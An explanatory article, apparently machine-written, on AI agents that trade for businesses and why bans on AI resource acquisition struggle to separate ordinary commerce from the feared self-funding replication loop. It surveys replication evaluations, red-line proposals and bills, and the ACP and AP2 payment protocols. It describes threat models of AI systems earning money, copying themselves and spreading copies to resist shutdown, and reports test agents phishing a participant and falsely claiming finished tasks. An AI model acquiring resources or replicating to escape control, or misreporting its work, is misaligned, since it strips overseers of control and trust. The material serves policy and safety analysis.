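# AI agents that trade for businesses and the problem of banning AI resource acquisition

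## Why AI resource acquisition is feared, and why ordinary trade looks the same

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as placing orders or paying bills, over many steps towards a goal. Most agents consist of a language model, which chooses each action, and a program called a scaffold, which carries it out by running code, using a web browser or calling a payment service. The operator is the person or company that runs the agent and sets its task, and the user is the person the agent serves. When an airline runs an agent that rebooks flights, the airline is the operator and the traveller is the user. A shopkeeper whose agent reorders her own stock is both.

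Resource acquisition means an AI system gaining control of money, computing power, accounts or other means of action. Some proposals to restrict AI would forbid it, because an AI system that can pay for its own operation is harder to stop. Meanwhile, companies are giving agents the means to spend. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI systems, sorts more than 1,000 finance-related tools for agents by how much freedom each one grants. Between December 2024 and July 2025, a growing share of newly published tools let an agent transfer assets or place trades, rather than only read and analyse data. The institute counted public listings and did not check that the tools worked as advertised, so the figures reflect what developers offered, not how much money moved.

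### The acquisition loop

The worry is about a cycle that pays for itself:

1. An AI system earns money, or obtains it some other way. Freelance work, sales and fraud would all serve.
2. It holds the money somewhere it can spend from without a person's approval.
3. It rents computing power from a cloud company, which sells time on its servers to customers with an account and a means of payment.
4. It runs more copies of itself on the rented machines. Each copy needs the scaffold and the model's weights, the long list of numbers that training produces and that make up the model. The new copies start earning too.
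5. It resists shutdown, for instance by spreading the copies over many providers and countries, so that closing one account leaves the rest running.

The simplest way for an operator to shut down most software is to stop paying the cloud company that runs it. A self-funding AI system, one that pays its own running costs from money it has earned or obtained, does not depend on the operator's payments. If it brings in more than it costs to run, it can use the surplus to pay for another copy. Earning a surplus is harder than it may look, because copies that sell the same service compete with each other and push down prices, and cloud companies can close accounts they distrust.

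Money and computing power help with almost any goal, so the loop doesn't require a system that wants freedom or bears its operator ill will. *Landmark new METR report*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, traces the motive to training: developers reward models for solving a problem by whatever means they find, or at least for convincing the developer that they have solved it. An agent with a hard task and too little computing power then has a reason to take more computing power. There is stronger evidence that models can do such things than that they will. The UK AI Security Institute tested models released up to October 2025 and found none that tried to replicate without prompting.

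### Where the idea came from

Later work builds on a description by Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023) at METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do on their own. In *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, they named the ability "autonomous replication and adaptation" (ARA). By their definition, a system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can, without human help, earn money, whether by freelancing or by online crime; turn that money or other assets into more computing power; install itself on new machines and improve itself; and recognise when a strategy is failing and try another.

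The definition deliberately doesn't require a system to be able to break out of its developer's computers, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if someone had already leaked or stolen the weights. They argued that once a system crosses that threshold, anyone trying to put a limit on the danger has to consider what thousands or millions of copies could do with years of running time. The copies could spend their money on multiplying further, running faster, or training more capable successors. Even crude schemes, such as ransomware or paying people to commit crimes, could do serious harm at that scale.

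The agents of 2023 were far from capable of this. Kinniment and colleagues built four of them from OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude and gave them twelve tasks that the researchers believed were easier than replicating in the wild. One task was to set up a Bitcoin wallet, and another was to install a small language model on a rented server. The agents completed only the easiest tasks. One agent took more than a hundred actions trying to phish a student who had agreed to take part, but it researched a different person with the same name. Human overseers overrode the agents' refusals because the study was testing ability, not willingness. The researchers warned that their tests could not rule out ARA in the next generation of models.

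In 2024 METR developed the idea into its "rogue replication" threat model (an account of how a particular harm would come about). In November 2025 it was still assessing OpenAI's models for rogue replication, and judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a low-risk step beyond its predecessors in this respect. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post reporting this. But METR's published work has since shifted mostly to agents used inside the companies that build them. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* tells assessors to examine a developer's internal incidents, whether its internal agents could get away with serious harm, and how much AI is speeding up the developer's own research.

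The same shift appears in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR asked whether agents could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents that run autonomously without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that internal agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, though not the means to make them highly robust. It expected that robustness to increase substantially within months. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before publication, which is a reason to treat the finding as cautious.

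This change of emphasis matters for a rule about commerce because an agent inside an AI company can use the servers already there without selling anything. Earning money is one way into the loop, so a ban on it would leave the others open.

### What the tests measure

The UK AI Security Institute's *RepliBench*, a set of 20 evaluations, is the most detailed public attempt to measure each part of the loop. The institute gives the number of tasks in the set as both 65 and 86. Its researchers worked backwards from the feared outcome using a form of fault tree analysis, an engineering method for tracing a failure to its component causes. They identified four abilities and split each into parts they could test.

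| Ability | What the system must do | Example task |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining weights | Extract its own weights from a controlled environment | Copy a model's weights to another server despite security measures |
| Obtaining resources | Get the money or computing power to run new copies | Open an account with Amazon's cloud service |
| Replicating onto compute | Set itself up on new machines | Create a working copy that can make a further copy |
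| Persistence | Keep its access and stay out of human control | Build a system for directing a network of machines |

The tasks that bear on trade are those under "obtaining resources". In the Amazon task, the agent must pass simulated email and text-message verification. Other tasks test whether it can handle cryptocurrency and persuade simulated people to hand over money. In the hardest task, the agent must produce a fake identity card and a matching selfie that can fool a simple version of a "know your customer" check, the identity check that banks must run on new clients. The institute used simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could.

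In the second quarter of 2025 the institute ran seven leading models through the benchmark. They were good at navigating cloud companies' websites, choosing servers of a suitable size and making cryptocurrency transactions. They had some success at persuasion. They failed the identity check completely, which the institute took to mean that a rogue system would face significant barriers to using the ordinary financial system unless a person helped it. The institute also expected scores on that check to rise as image generators improved. The best model scored above 50% on 15 of the benchmark's 20 groups of tasks, and on 9 in their hardest versions. The scoring is generous, since a model gets credit if any one of ten attempts succeeds.

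Failing RepliBench is more informative than passing it, because a model that cannot do the component tasks probably cannot replicate, while one that can do them all might still be unable to combine them against real defences. But a model can also score low on tasks it is able to do. Some models reported finishing tasks they had not begun, and others noticed that the setting was simulated and refused to continue.

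Later figures from the UK AI Security Institute cover 11 of the 20 evaluations. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, but by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The models did best at simplified versions of getting money and computing power, and worst at installing themselves on new machines and keeping their access. Demand probably explains this difference. Businesses want agents that can open accounts, rent servers and pay for things, and developers train for it, but few customers ask for an agent that can hide.

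The weaker half has since improved. *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter* (Zhou and Freeman, 2026) reported experiments at Anthropic in which GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, and stronger models replicated from start to finish under simplified conditions. Models small enough to run on household devices completed many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman expected small models to catch up by the end of 2026, based on past trends. The replicator they describe would break into poorly secured devices, such as television boxes, and run there without paying rent, so it would not need income.

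### The same ledger twice

For comparison, an AI agent might run a small shop, as Anthropic's Claude models have done in an experiment called Project Vend. In one week, the agent might sell 100 snacks at $3 each and pay $180 for the stock and $50 for the use of the language model it runs on.

| Entry | Amount |
|---|---|
| Sales, 100 snacks at $3 | $300 |
| Stock | −$180 |
| Model fees | −$50 |
| Left over | $70 |

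Suppose the shop's owner receives the $70 on Sunday evening and spends it on dinner, which is ordinary business. If the agent instead chooses, without telling anyone, to rent a server with the $70 and start another copy of itself, it has completed one round of the acquisition loop. Every line of the table is the same in both cases, so a tax inspector or a payment company looking at the week's sales could not tell them apart.

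The agent has paid its own running costs, listed under model fees, out of its revenue. That makes it "self-funding", even in the innocent case. Read literally, a rule against self-funding AI systems would apply to any shop that pays for its agent from its sales.

The next entry, the payment to the cloud company, would sometimes show the difference. But the owner may have told the agent to rent that server because she wants a second shop across town, and then her bank statement would match the rogue agent's there as well. Or she may have told it months ago to reinvest the profits as it saw fit. This is standing authority, which means permission given in advance for many later transactions that no person approves individually. It is not obvious whether a server rented under standing authority is her choice or the agent's.

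Growth doesn't distinguish the loop from ordinary trade either, because the compounding that makes the loop frightening is also how a successful chain of kiosks expands. Suppose each new shop needs $230 for its first week's stock and model fees, and then does as well as the first. If all the profit goes back into the business, the second shop opens after four weeks, the third after six, the fourth after seven and the fifth after eight. In practice, the shops would run out of customers sooner than that.

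The two shops differ in whether the owner knew about the second copy, whether she allowed it, and whether she can still switch it off. METR's definition of a rogue deployment also depends on human knowledge and permission. Sales records don't show any of these facts. A lawmaker who wants to ban the secret server but let the owner keep her $70 therefore has to decide which of these facts should make the transaction unlawful, and who could check that fact before the second copy is running.

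## What proposed bans and red lines say about resources

Most proposals to restrict AI cover replication, weapons, hacking and the training of new models, and don't mention money or trade. Only one red line in the main proposals applies to an agent's earnings, and its scope depends on an adverb that nobody has defined. One bill could still close the snack shop described earlier, because it would ban the model that the shop's agent runs on.

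A red line is a behaviour or capability that an agreement or law forbids for every AI system. An early set appears in the 2024 *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, usually called the Beijing statement, from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. In September 2025 two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which more than 300 prominent people have signed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligent AI to kill everyone if anyone builds it, published *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (S. 5493) in the US Congress.

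These texts mix capability bans, which forbid a system because of what it could do, with conduct bans, which forbid particular acts. A law against owning lock picks is a capability ban, while the law against burglary is a conduct ban. Officials enforce a capability ban by testing the system, ideally before release, and the ban applies even if the system has never misused the ability. To enforce a conduct ban, they need evidence of what the system did, and the owner's permission may be a complete defence.

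| Proposal | What it would restrict | Type | Does it reach trade? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDAIS, power-seeking line | Actions that "unduly increase its power and influence" | Conduct | Yes, if the gain is "undue" |
| IDAIS, replication line | Being able to copy or improve itself without human approval and assistance | Capability | Only where an agent can copy itself |
| Global Call | Nothing specific; its examples include self-replication | Mixed | No |
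| MIRI's draft treaty | Large training runs, AI chips and AI research | Conduct of developers and states | Only the sale of chips |
| S. 5493 | Superintelligence and systems with "precursor" traits | Capability | Not by name, but it could remove the models that agents use |

### The Beijing statement and the word "unduly"

Without the word "unduly", the power-seeking line would forbid the snack shop. The agent ends the week in control of $70 that it did not have on Monday, and money is a form of power. "Unduly" lets some gains through, but IDAIS gave no test for deciding which. A gain might be undue because:

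- it was more than the agent's task required;
- it was more than the owner had allowed;
- the agent got it by fraud or some other unlawful means;
- it was so large that people could no longer control the agent.

These tests give different results in some cases. An agent might rent a server for a second shop under an old instruction to reinvest the profits as it sees fit. The means are lawful, the sum is tiny and the owner has arguably given permission, but the agent fails the test of need if its task was to run one shop. An agent that cheats a customer out of $5 fails the test of means but passes the test of size. The word "its" is also unclear, because if the $70 belongs to the owner, perhaps only her power has grown.

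The Beijing signatories were writing a declaration, not a statute, and they called for methods to "operationalize" their red lines. They also wanted developers to show convincingly, in advance, that a system will not cross those lines, for example through experiments, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. A developer cannot prove beforehand that a system will never make an undue gain unless someone has first defined "undue gain". Courts have worked with vague terms such as "reasonable care" for centuries, but they give those terms meaning by deciding cases after the event.

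The replication line is more precise and has less to do with trade. It doesn't cover earning, so an agent that lacked the ability to copy itself could run one shop for years without breaking it. The line starts to matter when a copy of the agent is needed to run a second shop. The requirement for "explicit" approval seems to exclude standing authority, since an owner who once said "reinvest the profits" has not explicitly approved a copy. The line also requires human "assistance". Read literally, an agent that could start its own second copy once the owner had clicked "yes" would break the rule, because it would need her consent but not her help. Businesses already let cloud software start extra copies of a program when demand rises, and an agent that managed its own servers this way would also break the rule. It is less clear whether opening a second session with a model on its developer's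 servers counts as copying, since no weights move. The statement extends the line to new AI systems "of similar or greater abilities", but this doesn't settle whether a second session counts.

The statement mentions money in its red line on cyberattacks, under which no AI system should be able to independently carry out attacks that cause serious financial losses for their victims.

### The Global Call

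The organisers of the Global Call asked governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026 and left the definitions to scientists and diplomats. They offer examples without endorsing any of them. The examples cover both human uses of AI, such as mass surveillance, and the behaviour of AI systems themselves, but none concerns earning, holding or spending money. In workshops after the launch, participants repeatedly raised six areas: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. A rule on resource acquisition would fit only under loss of control.

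The example on self-replication would prohibit systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". It drops the Beijing requirement of human assistance, so a click of approval from the owner might now be enough. But a model that knows how to install itself on a server has that ability whether or not anyone has authorized it. The condition makes sense only as a requirement that developers build in a control that blocks replication and significant self-improvement until a person authorizes them.

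Another example, the "termination principle", more directly addresses the fear behind self-funding. It would prohibit the development of AI systems that people cannot immediately shut down if they lose meaningful control. A shop agent that pays its own model fees would be allowed as long as the owner or the company hosting the model could switch it off. An agent with identical accounts would be prohibited if it had hidden a working copy elsewhere. The principle requires human control without restricting income, which suits ordinary commerce. However, a regulator could not check compliance from the accounts and would have to test whether the agent can be shut down.

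### The MIRI treaty

MIRI's draft would prevent developers from building dangerous systems. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, and further training of an existing model above 10^23. Developers would have to report any permitted run above 10^22. Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it in a declared building under international monitoring. A new agency would supervise or ban research that makes AI more capable or more efficient.

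Articles I to XII contain no rule on what an AI agent may buy, sell or own. The only commerce they restrict is in chips and the machines that make them. Running a finished model (inference) stays legal within the monitoring rules, which are meant in part to distinguish "permitted inference from prohibited training". The snack shop would therefore stay open, and its owner could rewrite the agent's instructions as often as she liked, because the draft's definition of restricted methods excludes methods, such as prompting, that do not change a model's parameters.

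*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a paper version of the proposal, gives the reason for this focus. It argues that today's training methods do not produce agents that people could trust not to disempower humanity if they had the capacity. If that is right, a rule about money adds little, because a system that could overpower humanity would probably get round the rule, and a weaker system would do much less harm with a bank account.

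The treaty would still hinder the acquisition loop, because an AI system would find it hard to rent a large amount of computing power in secret. But the draft would let clusters of just under sixteen H100s operate unmonitored. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, enough to hold a trillion-parameter model at one byte per parameter. The treaty would do even less about Zhou and Freeman's replicators on household devices.

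### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

S. 5493 would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or one that could plan and carry out an attack that destroys humanity or strips it of power (Stan, 2026, *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*). Developers would also have to stop work on systems trained with 10^25 operations or more until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had staff and clear rules. That threshold is ten times MIRI's. After the pause, companies could build or sell advanced AI only with a charter from the department.

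The part that matters most for shops is a separate ban on "superintelligence precursor characteristics". No one could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system that displays even one of them. The bill lists six. Del Schlangen, in the libertarian magazine Reason, and Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describe five between them:

- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it;
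- hacking into computers;
- helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons;
- deceiving humans;
- modifying its own functions.

The sixth precursor is probably the ability to subvert shutdown commands. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Sanders and Casar from before the bill's introduction, lists that ability among dangerous capabilities. If that is the sixth, none of the six concerns getting money, computing power or accounts. But the bill defines a precursor as any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. If a court treated the six as examples rather than a complete list, a prosecutor could argue that an AI's ability to pay for its own computing power is also a precursor.

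The listed traits might still apply to the snack shop's agent. Taken literally, "deceive humans" covers nearly every agent that negotiates, because a language model that can haggle can also bluff about the highest price it will pay. The owner would then be deploying a forbidden system even if her agent had never misled anyone. Reading the phrase as covering only deception of the people who oversee a system would exempt more agents. But many shops would rent their models from the leading laboratories, and a model that can automate AI research is forbidden whatever job the customer gives it.

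### Other bills and official frameworks

Perrigo (2026) reported in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* that a UK bill also seeks to ban superintelligent AI. Such a ban would affect a shop only if its definition of superintelligence covered the model behind the shop's agent. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (U.S. Senate, 2025) would instead require the Secretary of Energy to set up an evaluation programme for advanced AI. Evaluators can measure whether a model could fund itself, and doing so doesn't require a ban on models that could.

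China's AI Safety Governance Framework, which a national standards committee published in 2024, is unusual in naming resources directly. Its list of future risks includes AI systems that acquire external resources on their own, replicate themselves and seek power. The framework catalogues risks and countermeasures, but it has no rule about what an agent may earn or spend.

### Can a capability ban spare commerce?

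One argument against capability bans is that they must also cover AI agents doing ordinary business, because running a shop takes the same skills as self-funding. To fund itself, an AI system has to find customers, charge more than its costs, collect the money and pay its suppliers. A shop agent does all of this. A cloud company that rents out servers is just another supplier, so an agent that can order crisps from a wholesaler's website has most of the skills it needs to order computing power. Any test strict enough to fail every system that could support itself would therefore also fail every competent shop agent.

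The argument succeeds against a ban on the ability to earn, but a capability ban could target other parts of the acquisition loop. To complete the loop, a system must also get hold of its own weights, install itself on new machines and keep running when people try to stop it. A shopkeeper doesn't need her agent to do any of these things. The UK AI Security Institute found that models did worst at installing themselves and keeping their access, so for a time a regulator could have banned these abilities with little effect on trade. The red lines on replication from Beijing and the Global Call are roughly bans of this type.

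Developers sell one model for many jobs. The model that answers a shop's emails also writes software and administers servers, and system administrators routinely copy large files to servers and start programs there. Zhou and Freeman's replication experiments suggest that the period when a ban would have had few drawbacks is ending. If success in a replication test were enough to breach a red line, shops would also lose the models that succeeded.

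A regulator could instead test the whole agent, including the model, its scaffold, accounts and permissions. An agent with a spending cap, no access to its own weights and no authority to open cloud accounts cannot easily replicate, even if the same model could do so with more freedom. This looks like the best way to reconcile a capability ban with commerce, but an operator can quickly remove such limits. Sanders and Casar anticipated this problem. Their summary defines superintelligence to include any system that "can easily be modified to exhibit" the forbidden capabilities. If the law includes that phrase, limits on a particular agent do little to keep it from being banned. If the phrase is left out, the law mainly governs what access people may give their agents, so it bans conduct by operators.

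### Acting before the harm

In Reason, Schlangen objects that S. 5493 appears to ban systems for what they could do rather than for harm they have done. Schlangen adds that the term "recursive self-improvement", meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, appears once in the bill without a definition, and that the criminal penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. The most damaging evidence comes from the sponsors, who wrote in a press release that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI". Both abilities are on the bill's list of precursors, so by the sponsors' description the bill would outlaw systems already in use. A shop owner who had read the press release could hardly argue that she didn't know the risk, and penalties could reach 20 years in prison in some cases, according to Cappelletti (2026) in *Sen. Bernie Sanders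 unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*.

The sponsors answer that waiting until after the harm may be too late. In a statement that Stan quoted, Sanders said that "when you are racing towards a cliff, you don't just ease up" but brake. He told Cappelletti that a system smarter than people could act independently of human control. In *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), which announced the bill, the sponsors also cited promises to halt that AI companies had broken. According to Roll Call, Casar told reporters that no other industry gets to set its safety rules by its own tolerance for risk. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

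Schlangen is right that S. 5493 is a capability ban, but that alone doesn't make it a bad law. Governments forbid private stocks of nerve gas without waiting for someone to use them, because nobody could undo the first use. The same reasoning applies to a system that could disempower humanity, but much less well to earning money. A bank can freeze $70, and a cloud company can close a server that an agent rented in secret. The loop becomes hard to reverse only when copies have spread beyond the reach of any one company. This is a reason to regulate replication early and strictly, and income more gently.

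Schlangen's point about today's models is harder to answer. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, but the provisions that Reason described include no exception to the precursor ban for useful models. The bill has little chance in the current Congress. In November Casar suggested a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement alone, which could apply to a shop in fewer ways. It could still cover one if the drafters again banned the ability to automate research rather than the act.

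Opponents of a ban prefer to watch for harm. *Banning AI superintelligence would be a historic mistake* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, recommends incident monitoring and audits of high-risk systems, arguing that today's AI systems are tools and "not autonomous threats". That description now looks outdated, given what METR found about rogue deployments inside AI companies. Even so, monitoring suits resource acquisition because the early steps are reversible. It works only if the monitors can recognise those steps, and a shop's sales records would not be enough for that.

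### Would a ban on resource acquisition make a good red line?

The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by a group that includes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, proposes that an effective red line should have three properties: clarity (the forbidden behaviour is well defined and measurable), obvious unacceptability (breaking the rule causes severe harm and clearly violates society's norms) and universality (the rule applies consistently across contexts, places and times). The nine possible red lines it discusses include self-replication, hacking and impersonating a human, but not resource acquisition.

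It is hard to write a ban on resource acquisition that is both clear and limited to obviously unacceptable behavior. A rule that no AI system may control money is clear, because an inspector could check who can spend from an account. But it would also ban a vending agent that pays for its stock, which almost nobody finds unacceptable. Most people would find it unacceptable for an AI system to gather resources in order to escape human control, but to enforce a rule against that, an inspector would have to establish what the money was for. The two snack shops had identical accounts until the server was rented.

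A ban on acquiring resources would also be hard to make universal. The World Economic Forum group says a behavioural red line holds even when the AI system is carrying out a human request. If that applied to acquiring money, the owner's consent would be no defence, although consent is what makes the snack shop ordinary business. If consent is a defence, the rule depends on what each country's law treats as valid permission. A business might lawfully give its agent broad authority over an account in one country but not in another.

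By the group's own standard, a ban can fail a criterion and still be acceptable. The group admits that a ban on advising people about weapons of mass destruction is hard to define, since effective advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. But helping someone build a nerve agent is so plainly wrong that an unclear boundary is tolerable. Earning money is usually welcome, so an unclear boundary there would put a lot of lawful trade under suspicion.

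The comparison with hacking suggests a narrower rule. "Breaking into" a computer already means entering without permission, so a red line against it doesn't need an exception for a technician the owner invited. The equivalent words for money are "theft" and "fraud". A red line against AI systems that steal or defraud would do well on all three criteria, and legitimate shops could easily comply with it. But it wouldn't cover an AI system that earned money honestly and used it to pay for its escape.

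## How agents pay with a person's card: spending tokens and signed mandates

A payment record could show whether a shop owner allowed her agent to rent a server, if it included her permission. The shop's sales records don't show this. Two systems for agents that pay by card do part of the job. OpenAI and the payments company Stripe launched the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP) in September 2025. It limits a charge to one seller and a maximum amount. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) the same month. It includes mandates, digitally signed records of what a person allowed an agent to buy.

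A protocol is a set of rules for the messages that computers exchange. Under both protocols, a card purchase still goes through the existing card system. The buyer's bank pays the seller's payment company, and the agent directs the money without holding it.

Suppose the owner of the snack shop asks a shopping agent to buy canvas shoes in size 9. The pair she likes costs $45, including tax and delivery.

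### Stripe and OpenAI's spending token

The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Architecture* page describes four parties: the buyer, the agent, the seller and a payment provider, which stores card details and processes charges. The purchase goes like this:

1. The owner describes the shoes, the agent shows her some options, and she picks the $45 pair.
2. The agent opens a checkout session with the shoe shop's server. The shop calculates the total and confirms that it has the shoes.
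3. The agent shows her the total, and she authorises the payment without leaving the chat.
4. The agent sends her card details to the payment provider, along with limits on how the shop may use them. This message is the delegated payment request.
5. The provider stores the card and returns a token, a string of characters that stands in for it.
6. The agent passes the token to the shop, which uses it to charge the card. The provider enforces the limits.
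7. The shop sends the shoes.

The limits in step 4 are the heart of the system. The Agentic Commerce Protocol's *Delegate payment* reference requires six fields, which for the shoes might look like this:

| Field | Sample value | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `reason` | `one_time` | The token is good for one purchase |
| `max_amount` | `4500` | The shop can charge at most $45.00, counted in cents |
| `currency` | `usd` | The charge must be in US dollars |
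| `merchant_id` | `shoe_shop_12` | Only this shop can use the token |
| `checkout_session_id` | `cs_shoes_45` | The token pays for this checkout only |
| `expires_at` | `2026-12-05T18:30:00Z` | The token stops working at 6:30 p.m. UTC |

The protocol currently supports no value of `reason` other than `one_time`.

Stripe's version of the stand-in is the Shared Payment Token. According to Stripe's *Process payment credentials from an agent*, the token refers to a card stored in the agent's Stripe account and never reveals the card number. The shop can see the card's brand and last four digits. It may also see Stripe's estimates of risk, such as the likelihood that the card is stolen or that a bot is using it. The bot estimate is of limited help when legitimate customers also use bots. To charge the card, the shop attaches the token to a PaymentIntent, which is Stripe's record of a charge. Stripe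 then notifies both the shop and the agent. The agent can revoke the token any time before the shop uses it. Refunds work as if the owner had given the shop her card directly.

The shoe shop, not the company behind the agent, is the merchant of record, meaning the seller legally responsible for the sale. The shop sets the price, delivers the goods and takes payment through its own provider. According to the Agentic Commerce Protocol overview, it can also decline orders from a particular agent. If a sole falls off, the owner complains to the shop, as she would if she had bought the pair on its website.

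### What the token leaves out

The limits mainly protect the owner from the seller. The shop can't charge her $450 by mistake, or charge her again next month. The limits protect her much less from the agent, because the agent sets them. Stripe has the agent match the maximum to the transaction total, so if the agent had put a $90 pair in the cart, the token would have allowed $90. She protects herself from the agent when she looks at the total and decides whether to approve it.

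The delegated payment request has fields for the card, the limits, a billing address, fraud signals and miscellaneous notes, but none for the buyer's approval. The word "authorized" in the sample request is the recommended action after a fraud check. To prove that the owner agreed to buy the shoes, the platform would have to produce its own logs.

This gap matters when an agent has standing authority to buy. A token works once, so an agent that restocks a shop every week needs a new token every week. The protocol's designers expect the buyer to authorise each payment. But a platform that kept her card on file could request later tokens without asking her, and those requests would look just like the first.

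The token is better evidence of which company was involved. ACP uses "agent" to mean an AI platform, and the agent's Stripe account would in practice belong to a business such as OpenAI, not to a language model. An AI system acting for itself would have to open its own account or misuse someone else's. Opening one would probably require passing an identity check, which every model failed when the UK AI Security Institute tested them in 2025. Misusing an existing account would be easier for an agent that already works for the account's owner, and the resulting tokens would be valid.

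### Google's signed mandates

AP2 uses digital signatures and hashes to deal with the missing approval. To sign a document digitally, someone combines it with a secret number, the private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the holder of the private key signed the document and that nobody has changed it since. A hash is a short fingerprint of a document, and changing even one character of the document changes its hash.

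AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the current specification, divides the work among five roles:

- The **shopping agent** finds the goods, fills the cart and makes the purchase.
- The **merchant** sets the price and supplies the goods.
- The **credential provider**, for example a digital wallet, holds the card details and releases a payment token.
- The **merchant payment processor** takes the payment on the shop's behalf.
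- The **trusted surface** is a screen that shows the person what she is agreeing to and collects her consent.

The trusted surface must be ordinary software with no language model in it. The merchant, wallet and processor may use language models to communicate, but they must check mandates with conventional code that gives the same answer every time.

The names of the mandates have changed since 2025. The AP2 overview from the first release describes an Intent Mandate for purchases made in the person's absence, a Cart Mandate for carts she approves herself, and a Payment Mandate for the card network. Version 0.2 has two types, a Checkout Mandate that covers what the agent may buy and a Payment Mandate that covers how it may pay. Each can be open, which sets conditions for a future purchase, or closed, which authorises one particular purchase. Much of the security research still uses the older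 names.

For the shoes, the four documents might contain the following. The fields come from AP2's *Checkout Mandate* and AP2's *Payment Mandate*.

| Mandate | Sample contents | Who signs | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open Checkout | One pair, item `canvas_9`; allowed merchant: the shoe shop; the agent's public key | The owner, through the trusted surface | Merchant |
| Open Payment | At most `5000` USD cents; allowed payee: the shoe shop; hash of the open Checkout Mandate; the agent's public key; expiry time | The owner, through the trusted surface | Wallet, card network, payment processor |
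| Closed Checkout | The shop's signed checkout (one pair, $45, delivery and return terms) and its hash, `k3Jx…` | The owner if present, otherwise the agent | Merchant |
| Closed Payment | Transaction `k3Jx…`; payee: the shoe shop; `4500` USD cents; card ending 4242 | The owner if present, otherwise the agent | Wallet, card network, payment processor |

The two closed mandates carry the same hash, which ties the payment to one cart. If a thief attached the Payment Mandate to a different cart, the hashes would not match and the purchase would fail.

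### Buying while the person is present

When the owner stays to approve the purchase herself, she needs only the two closed mandates. AP2's *Flow Examples* sets out the steps:

1. The agent fills a cart at the shoe shop, and the shop signs the checkout. Its signature commits the shop to these goods at this price.
2. The agent asks her wallet which cards are available and selects one.
3. The agent drafts both mandates and sends them to the trusted surface, which displays them.
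4. She approves them, perhaps with a fingerprint, and the trusted surface signs them.
5. The agent sends the Payment Mandate to the wallet, which checks it and returns a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the Checkout Mandate to the shop. The shop compares the mandate with the cart it signed and starts the payment.
7. The payment processor checks that the token belongs to this checkout and takes the money.
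8. The shop and the processor issue signed receipts.

The main gain over ACP is a signed record of her approval that the shop and the wallet can each check independently. This is a modest improvement for a person at her phone. According to the specification, an ordinary online checkout can often replace this flow.

Under AP2, "signed by the owner" can mean either of two arrangements. In one, a bank or other issuer has given the owner a digital credential, which produces a signature when she approves. In the other, the company that provides the agent signs with its own key after collecting her consent. A shop that accepts the company's signature is trusting the company to have asked her. AP2 also allows one company to play several roles, or all five. A company that provided the agent, the screen and the wallet would be checking records it had produced itself.

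### Buying after the person has left

The two protocols differ more when nobody is there to approve the cart. Suppose the shoes cost $60 today, and the owner asks the agent to wait until they cost $50 or less.

The agent drafts the two open mandates and repeats back what it understands she wants. She approves them on the trusted surface and leaves. On Thursday the price drops to $45. The agent fills the cart, and the shop signs the checkout. The agent then writes the closed mandates, signs them with its own key, and sends them together with the open mandates to the parties that must check them.

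The shop checks that it is an allowed merchant and that the cart contains one pair of the listed shoes. The wallet checks that the shop is an allowed payee and that $45 is within the $50 limit. Both check that the agent's signature matches the public key the owner approved, so another agent that stole her open mandate couldn't use it. The checking software must treat any type of condition it doesn't recognise as failed. A merchant or wallet that can't resolve a condition can also ask the owner to approve the purchase herself.

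The language model doesn't need access to the agent's key. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* suggests that conventional code examine each closed mandate before signing it. That code would then control spending instead of the model.

The conditions have to be quite literal. The item list works by product number, so the owner can't sign a mandate for "comfortable shoes" and expect the shop's software to check for comfort. Someone, probably the agent, must first turn her wish into a list of acceptable products. The units are also easy to confuse, because AP2 defines the limit on a single payment as a whole number of cents, but a short example on the same page sets it at 100.50. If one company's software wrote $50 as 5000 and another's read the figure as dollars, the owner would have approved shoes costing up to $5,000.

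### Standing authority for a shop

An open mandate for one pair of shoes gives the agent narrow standing authority, but AP2 also allows a Payment Mandate that the agent can use repeatedly. One condition sets the frequency, from daily to yearly or on demand, with an optional limit on the number of uses. Another sets a total budget, and applying it requires a running record of what the agent has already spent.

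The snack shop spends $180 a week on stock. The owner could sign a mandate with these conditions:

- frequency: `WEEKLY`, at most 52 times;
- each payment: at most $180;
- total budget: $9,360;
- allowed payee: the wholesaler.

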